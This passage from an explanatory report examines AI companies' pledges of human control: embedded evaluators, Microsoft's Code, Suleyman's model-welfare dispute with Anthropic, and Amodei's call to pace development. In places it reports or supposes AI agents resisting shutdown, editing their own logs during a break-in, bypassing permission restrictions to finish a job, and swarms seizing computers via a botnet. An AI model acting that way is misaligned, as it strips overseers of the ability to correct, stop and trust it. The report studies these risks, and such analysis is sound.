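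At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, the accord's first deadline. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If Meta missed these dates, the White House could complain, but the accord provides no penalty.

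### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. These evaluators could notice things that a company would never publish, such as internal messages in which an engineer wonders whether an alarm matters. An ordinary auditor sees only the report written afterwards.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August for a pilot review of its AI monitoring system. The researchers had access to internal code and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

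On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out their terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than it had proposed.
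- Transluce will spend about six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms protect it fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

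Mowshowitz thinks the agreements are worth having but fall well short of what Altman promised. The four evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain people, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The last limit matters most here, because someone with that job could have told the public whether OpenAI was keeping its promise of human control. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

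Anthropic has gone further by giving a six-person team from METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasted this with an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it. The company being examined agrees to the terms of all these arrangements, so it can refuse to renew them.

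### If Microsoft dropped a Human Control Requirement

Suppose Microsoft has adopted its Code by March 2027, customers complain that its agents keep stopping in the middle of the night, and Microsoft then removes the rule that a model needs new permission to continue past an agreed stopping point.

Anybody who compared the two versions of the published Code would know if Microsoft had deleted the rule. If Microsoft kept the rule but stopped training models to follow it, the engineers would know, and a customer might find out if an agent kept changing invoices three hours after it should have stopped.

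Nadella or Microsoft's board could overrule a decision to drop the rule. A customer could object if its contract included the rule. Other people could complain, but the Code gives them no right to have the rule restored. Microsoft didn't sign the White House accord, so dropping the rule wouldn't break a promise to the President.

SB 53 would require Microsoft to publish and justify the change if the rule were part of its official safety framework, but the Code is a separate document. The FTC or a state attorney general could act if Microsoft kept telling customers that its agents always stopped on time. The European Commission could ask whether the risk of losing control was still acceptable if the model was powerful enough and on sale in the EU. That is probably the only way an outsider could challenge a change that Microsoft had announced honestly.

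OpenAI would answer to more people if it made the same change. Its safety committee could block the next model's release until the company restored the rule. Bonta's office could raise the change at one of the quarterly meetings that OpenAI's senior staff have agreed to attend, and could go to court if it thought the directors had put revenue ahead of the mission.

### Why voluntary promises still matter

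A specific promise is useful even if nobody can enforce it, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Mowshowitz could say exactly how OpenAI's agreements with evaluators fell short because Altman had promised employee-level access. If Altman had promised only to work closely with experts, the same agreements would have seemed to keep that promise. Bonta's claim of deception likewise depends on OpenAI having made assurances about safety.

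Outsiders can also test whether Microsoft's models follow its Code. An engineer at a bank could ask an MAI model to transfer files, order it to stop halfway and publish what happened. Because Microsoft wrote this scenario, it would find it hard to argue that she had misunderstood what it meant by control.

Laws against deception give companies some reason to promise less, but people can notice when they do. For example, anyone can compare the two versions of Meta's framework and ask why the newer one no longer contains the explicit pledge to stop development.

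## How competition shapes what the companies say about control

The companies also compare their promises with what rivals are doing. Zuckerberg and Suleyman both explained human control partly by describing the kind of company they didn't want to run. These comparisons can make a vague promise clearer by showing what the company wants to rule out, but they aren't always fair to the rivals.

### The rivals behind each promise

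In his letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with unnamed others who wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. Many readers probably thought of OpenAI, whose Charter defines AGI by the economically valuable work it could do. That definition does not cover who should direct such systems. Seven weeks before the letter, Altman had written that superintelligence should be cheap and widely available so that nobody had too much of it, which is fairly close to what Zuckerberg wanted.

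Safe Superintelligence's founders contrasted their company with laboratories that have product cycles and short-term commercial pressures. They didn't name OpenAI, where two of them had worked, but most readers would have thought of it. OpenAI seldom defines its own promise against a particular rival. When California sued, OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faced the same challenge. Perhaps OpenAI has less need to explain why people should choose it because it is already well ahead.

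Suleyman rejected the idea of a race to AGI in his essay of November 2025. The next month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft wouldn't keep developing a system that might run away from people, and called this "kind of a novel position in the industry", according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Executive Vows To Halt AI Work If It Imperils Humanity*. The position wasn't very novel, since Meta's policy at the time still included its explicit pledge to stop development, and OpenAI's already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Suleyman declined in the same interview to judge how other companies were operating, but nine months later he judged one of them harshly.

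### Suleyman's dispute with Anthropic

On 16 September 2026 Suleyman published an essay, *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, criticising how Anthropic trains its Claude models. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. In that document, the company wrote that it isn't sure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter for their own sake), and that the question is serious enough to call for caution.

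Suleyman's best argument is that this training is circular. If Anthropic trains Claude on a text that describes its moral status as uncertain, and Claude later gives a user the same description, the user learns only what was in the text. This seems right, and it also applies to Microsoft's models, since a user would learn just as little from their denials of consciousness.

Suleyman also objects to Anthropic encouraging human traits in Claude, such as curiosity about its own existence. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic held a "retirement interview" with an older model, Claude Opus 3, and gave it a blog because it said it would like to keep sharing its reflections. A blog is fairly harmless, but Suleyman worries that a far more capable system that has learned to expect freedoms and protections might resist being switched off.

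That is a claim about how models behave, and the circularity argument doesn't support it. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* reports that Suleyman himself called it a hypothesis to test by experiment. Researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on documents saying it may have interests and the other on documents saying it has none. They could order both to stop halfway through a task and see whether either resisted. Until somebody runs such an experiment well, his worry is plausible but unproven.

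Anthropic's position on human oversight is also much closer to Microsoft's than Suleyman's essay suggests. In the same constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to put safety ahead of its other values, even its own ethical judgement. Safety here mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may disagree with an instruction and refuse to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction or shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that training might have given Claude bad values without anybody noticing, which is close to his reason for wanting limits.

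*We must not sleepwalk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman dislikes the phrase "conscientious objector", which Anthropic uses in telling Claude that it may refuse even the company's own requests. If a manager at Anthropic asked Claude to write a misleading letter to a regulator, Claude could refuse. If the company then decided to retrain Claude to refuse less often, Claude could say that this was a mistake but would have to let it happen.

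Microsoft's models also have to refuse some requests, but Anthropic gives Claude more room to refuse on the basis of its own ethical judgement. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic encourages Claude to think of its values as its own, even though Anthropic gave it those values. Using its own judgement probably makes Claude less predictable than a model that follows written rules, and Suleyman is right to see some risk in that. But a model that relied only on rules would be more likely to write the misleading letter if nobody had thought to forbid it.

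Suleyman had made much the same argument a year earlier. In his August 2025 essay on "seemingly conscious AI", he wrote, "We must build AI for people; not to be a digital person" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Larissa Schiavo, a critic cited in *Industry Reacts to Microsoft’s Warning on ‘Seemingly Conscious AI’*, replied that researchers can work on model welfare and safety at the same time, and Anthropic attempts to do both in its constitution.

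A critic on the forum LessWrong raised a more worrying objection in *Mustafa Suleyman's Seemingly Conscious AI post*. If an AI made a sustained and persuasive case that it was conscious, the critic would treat this as a safety emergency, whether or not the AI was right. Training models never to make that case could hide the warning. Microsoft could partly address this by looking for signs of self-interest inside its models instead of relying on what they write. But if it also trained those signs away, its auditors would have less evidence to find.

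Suleyman also has a business reason to persuade customers that Microsoft's own models are easier to control. Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic and pays to use its models, and he said in June 2026 that Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" those payments. *Is it time to write some enforceable Laws of Robotics?*, a post on the blog A stick a dog and a box with something in it, made a similar point about the 2025 essay, saying that the essay put "clear blue water" between Microsoft and its rivals but that this "doesn't invalidate the argument". The same is true of the later essay. Suleyman did not question Anthropic's motives, and he called its staff "thoughtful, principled, and intellectually honest", as Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* reported.

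### Amodei's essay and the four responses

Four days before Suleyman's essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a large network of hijacked computers.

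Amodei didn't propose a halt. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and protect their models, and wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
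3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also adopt the evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that he had not endorsed the whole plan.

Nadella replied on X on 13 September. According to News' *Microsoft chief backs pacing AI, independent evaluators for superintelligence* (2026), he welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and the idea of embedded evaluators. This is weaker than Altman's pledge, since Nadella doesn't seem to have promised to let evaluators into Microsoft. The next day Suleyman told Fortune that it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that Suleyman thought this would mean the laboratories telling third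 parties how capable their models were.

Zuckerberg was the least enthusiastic, suggesting on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He cited Meta's delay of Muse to argue that companies already have good reasons to be careful. Safe Superintelligence doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, offered a different compromise. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would suit a company like Safe Superintelligence, which already releases nothing. But, like OpenAI's staged release, it wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

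A company's place in the race might explain some of these responses, but it doesn't predict them very well. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. Those two, which committed themselves to evaluators, would stay ahead if everybody slowed down equally. If only the leaders slowed down, companies behind them could catch up, which might explain why Microsoft welcomed pacing. But Meta was behind too, and Zuckerberg saw no need for pacing.

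### Nadella's two kinds of control

In his post about slowing down, Nadella also wrote that superintelligence isn't worth pursuing unless it helps humanity and stays under human control. He wrote that businesses should control their "unique and tacit knowledge", meaning what their staff know how to do that competitors can't easily copy. NDTV Profit's *AI Slowdown Debate* reports that he wants companies to be able to build this knowledge into models whose weights they control, without depending on a single AI provider.

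Control over a supplier is different from control over an AI system. A dairy company might train its own version of a model on thirty years of notes about how its cheesemakers adjust for wet summers. Because the company would control the weights, no supplier could raise the price of the model or use the notes to help another dairy. But the model might still keep ordering milk after the production manager told it to stop. Owning the weights would let the company retrain the model afterwards, but wouldn't make it stop when told.

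Microsoft sells custom models of this kind. Microsoft AI's home page displays "Humanist Superintelligence" above endorsements from business customers, including one from the farming cooperative Land O'Lakes that praises the custom models. A customer could easily conclude that paying for more control over its data also increases human control over AI.

Nadella spoke more directly about human control the following month. In Free Press Journal's *Trust The Model The Least*, he called for strict controls outside the model, including human oversight, audits and tamper-proof logs. This is good advice, especially after agents had edited their own logs during the break-in. It also benefits Microsoft, which sells security and cloud services to many of the businesses that would follow it.

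He also claimed that a handful of entities shouldn't control how the world governs AI. Many people outside the industry would agree. Microsoft would also benefit if more entities had a say, because Anthropic and OpenAI were setting the terms of the debate, and a wider group would almost certainly include Microsoft.

### Whom the promises are meant to persuade

Researchers may be the most important audience, because a few hundred people can do much of this work and every company wants them. In June 2025 Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, disputed this, telling employees that such offers were for a small number of senior roles. The New York Times reported that summer that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta, then accepted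 after Zuckerberg doubled the offer.

Few companies can match such offers, so rivals need another way to attract people. Safe Superintelligence can offer researchers years of work without a product deadline. Anthropic offers a reputation for caution, which Amodei also uses to try to influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that when candidates join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts how well this signal works.

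Researchers are also hard to fool for long, because someone who joins to work on safety soon finds out how much computing power her team gets. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 after complaining that his team got too little, and joined Anthropic within weeks. A company that breaks a promise to its researchers can therefore lose them to a competitor. The public is easier to mislead because it can't see how a company divides its computing power.

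The companies tell consumers less about oversight and more about what AI will do for them. Meta offers each person an agent that shares their goals. When Microsoft launched seven models in June 2026, Suleyman described AI that exists "to serve humans, not replace them", according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*. One of the seven was a coding model for GitHub. If a business used it to do the same work with fewer programmers, the model would serve the business but replace some programmers, and Microsoft's promise of control would not prevent that.

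Zuckerberg published his letter hours before Meta's quarterly earnings call, on a day when the company said it expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025. Investors want to know what such spending is for, and the letter gave them a grand reason. That may well have affected when he published it, but companies often announce plans around earnings calls, so the date is weak evidence of whether he believed what he wrote.

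Anthropic had already confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock-market listing when Amodei's essay came out. Alberto describes a range of interpretations of the essay, from marketing before the listing to a proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough. A warning that AI could take over the internet might impress investors with the technology's power, but a promise to develop it more slowly could put them off.

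The companies also address lawmakers and officials, a smaller audience with more power. A week after Suleyman published his essay on model welfare, The Cipher Brief reprinted it as *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) for readers who work in national security. He also told CNBC that "regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word", according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. A company that has already written a code of conduct has some influence over which rules lawmakers consider reasonable.

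Microsoft published that code on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, but must have started work on it in the spring, before both the essay and the break-in at Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reported that the company had been working on it for five to six months. The timing makes the code look like a reply to Amodei, and Microsoft could still have chosen the publication date, or some of the wording, with him in mind.

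### When a promise shows that a company means it

A costly signal is a statement or act that is credible because a company that didn't mean it would find it too expensive. When people believe that a company cares about human control, the company gains, for example through better recruits and more customers. A promise of human control works as a costly signal, separating sincere companies from insincere ones, only if keeping it costs a sincere company less than that gain and an insincere company more.

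The numbers below are invented. B is $100 million. The cost is what the company gives up minus the value it puts on any extra safety it gets.

| Promise | Cost to a sincere company | Cost to an insincere company | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a page of principles | $1 million | $1 million | Both |
| Let outside evaluators look at anything | $40 million | $250 million | Only the sincere company |
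| Delay a risky model by six months | $300 million | $400 million | Neither |

Readers can't tell from a page of principles whether a company is sincere, because the page is worth publishing either way. Evaluators are more useful because, although they take up staff time at any company, at an insincere one they also find the messages in which managers agreed to ignore a failed test. The delay costs both companies $400 million in sales, but the sincere company values the extra safety at $100 million, so its net cost is $300 million. That is still far more than B, so neither company would accept the delay just to be believed.

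Suppose a frightening accident makes people care much more about safety, and B rises to $350 million. The insincere company now lets in evaluators too, because being believed is worth more to it than avoiding the embarrassment. The sincere company can set itself apart only by accepting the delay, which costs it $300 million and would cost the insincere company $400 million.

This makes promises from the autumn of 2026 harder to interpret. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a company probably gained more by seeming careful than it had in 2023, so the same promise was weaker evidence that the company meant it. A company can also benefit from a promise as soon as it makes it, then weaken the commitment later. Altman promised evaluators employee-level access in September, and OpenAI agreed to narrower terms in November. OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for this, such as protecting confidential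 information, but a company that had never meant the promise might have done the same.

### What the promises have cost so far

Safe Superintelligence has given up the most for its size. It has had no revenue since 2024, and Sutskever turned down Meta's offer for the whole company. Someone who wanted only money would probably have sold, though a very ambitious founder might have refused because he expected the company to be worth far more one day. His refusal is good evidence that he values independence, but weaker evidence that he puts safety ahead of capabilities.

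OpenAI has lost weeks of training time to pauses and has postponed a release. The pauses followed accidents that were already public or soon would be, so even a company that cared mainly about its reputation might have paused. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be better evidence of OpenAI's motives, because the worrying results came from internal tests and OpenAI could probably have released the model without outsiders learning about them for some time.

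Meta gave up months of sales when it held back Muse, even though nobody outside the company would have known the safety work was unfinished if it had released the product. But an agent that changes people's passwords is also a bad product, so Meta had commercial reasons to wait. Meta has given up almost nothing for its main promise, that individual users will direct their own superintelligence, because that is the product it wants to sell.

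Microsoft has given up very little to follow its Code so far, because it published the draft before training any models on it. It is also working on a general-purpose model despite its promise of narrow systems. Limiting access to its vulnerability-finding model probably cost it some sales, but that decision didn't come from the Code.

If Microsoft trains its models on the Code as planned, the Code should start costing it business in 2027. A bank might then give the same overnight job to a Microsoft agent and a competitor's agent, and forget to grant both a permission they need. The Microsoft agent would stop and report that it had failed, while the other would find a way around the restriction and finish by morning. Some customers would prefer the competitor's agent until it bypassed a restriction that mattered. If Microsoft kept its rule while losing those customers, outsiders would have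 much better evidence that it meant what it wrote.

Anthropic doesn't fully pass this test either. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, but Mowshowitz thinks it does so only sometimes.

### The case for taking the promises seriously

Some of the people making these promises held their views before they had these companies to promote. Suleyman published *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, in September 2023, six months before he joined Microsoft. He argued that societies had to find a way to contain powerful technologies such as AI and synthetic biology, although history gave little reason to expect success. Containment in the book covers not only limits on individual models but also audits, control over the supply of advanced chips, and agreements between governments.

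He had a commercial interest in AI at the time, since he ran Inflection AI, a start-up with its own chatbot. But warning that a technology may be impossible to contain is unlikely to help sell it, and he could hardly have been preparing for a dispute between Microsoft and Anthropic three years later. He also published his August 2025 essay before Microsoft became free to pursue AGI that October.

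Sutskever was already leading OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence in July 2023, almost a year before he founded Safe Superintelligence. He seems unlikely to have adopted the concern only to raise money, since he was working on it that early and already had a senior job at OpenAI.

Competition can lead a company to make promises about control that suit its business, even if everyone who speaks for it is sincere. People who work on AI hold many different views about control, and a company that sells to businesses will find it easier to promote an executive who believes in limited, obedient systems than one who thinks nobody should build agents at all. Zuckerberg may honestly believe that individuals should direct superintelligence, but that belief also suits Meta, which has billions of individual users.

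When CNBC asked Suleyman about the calls to slow down, he said, "I don't think it's self-interested." Amodei complained that Anthropic's warnings had led people to accuse it of hype and of trying to capture regulators. Neither response proves much, since an insincere executive would say the same. But a warning that benefits a company can still be correct, and readers can check the evidence about the break-in at Hugging Face without knowing anyone's motives.

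### What happens to a careful company

A sincere company may still be unable to keep its promise if its rivals are less careful. Suleyman acknowledged this collective action problem in his November 2025 essay.

Suppose two developers have each nearly finished an agent for hospitals. Proper testing would take another two months, and hospitals are about to sign three-year contracts. If both developers test, they divide the market and the agents are safe. If only one tests, the other gets nearly all the contracts. Each may therefore skip the tests for fear that the other will, although both would prefer that both test. Being sincere about safety isn't enough, because each developer also has to trust the other to test.

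An agreement between competitors to test their models could solve this problem, if somebody could check that both sides were keeping to it. The need for such checks is the main reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies before the companies agree on limits. Suleyman's idea of telling third parties what each model can do would also help, though the leading companies would have more to reveal than those trying to catch up.

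Competition law exists to prevent this kind of agreement, because when two companies promise each other to delay a product, their customers have to wait and can't turn to a competitor. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support. Because laws take time, he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

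Governments have shown little enthusiasm for a slowdown so far. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei wants any slowdown to leave the United States ahead of China, and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China's Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Chinese developers would understandably be reluctant to slow down on those terms.

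If the companies did agree, outsiders would learn little about which of them were sincere. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so an insincere company could join without giving up much. But the agreement would also be easier to keep for the same reason. The hospital developers could test their agents without losing their contracts, and patients would get safer agents even if one of the developers had never cared about safety.
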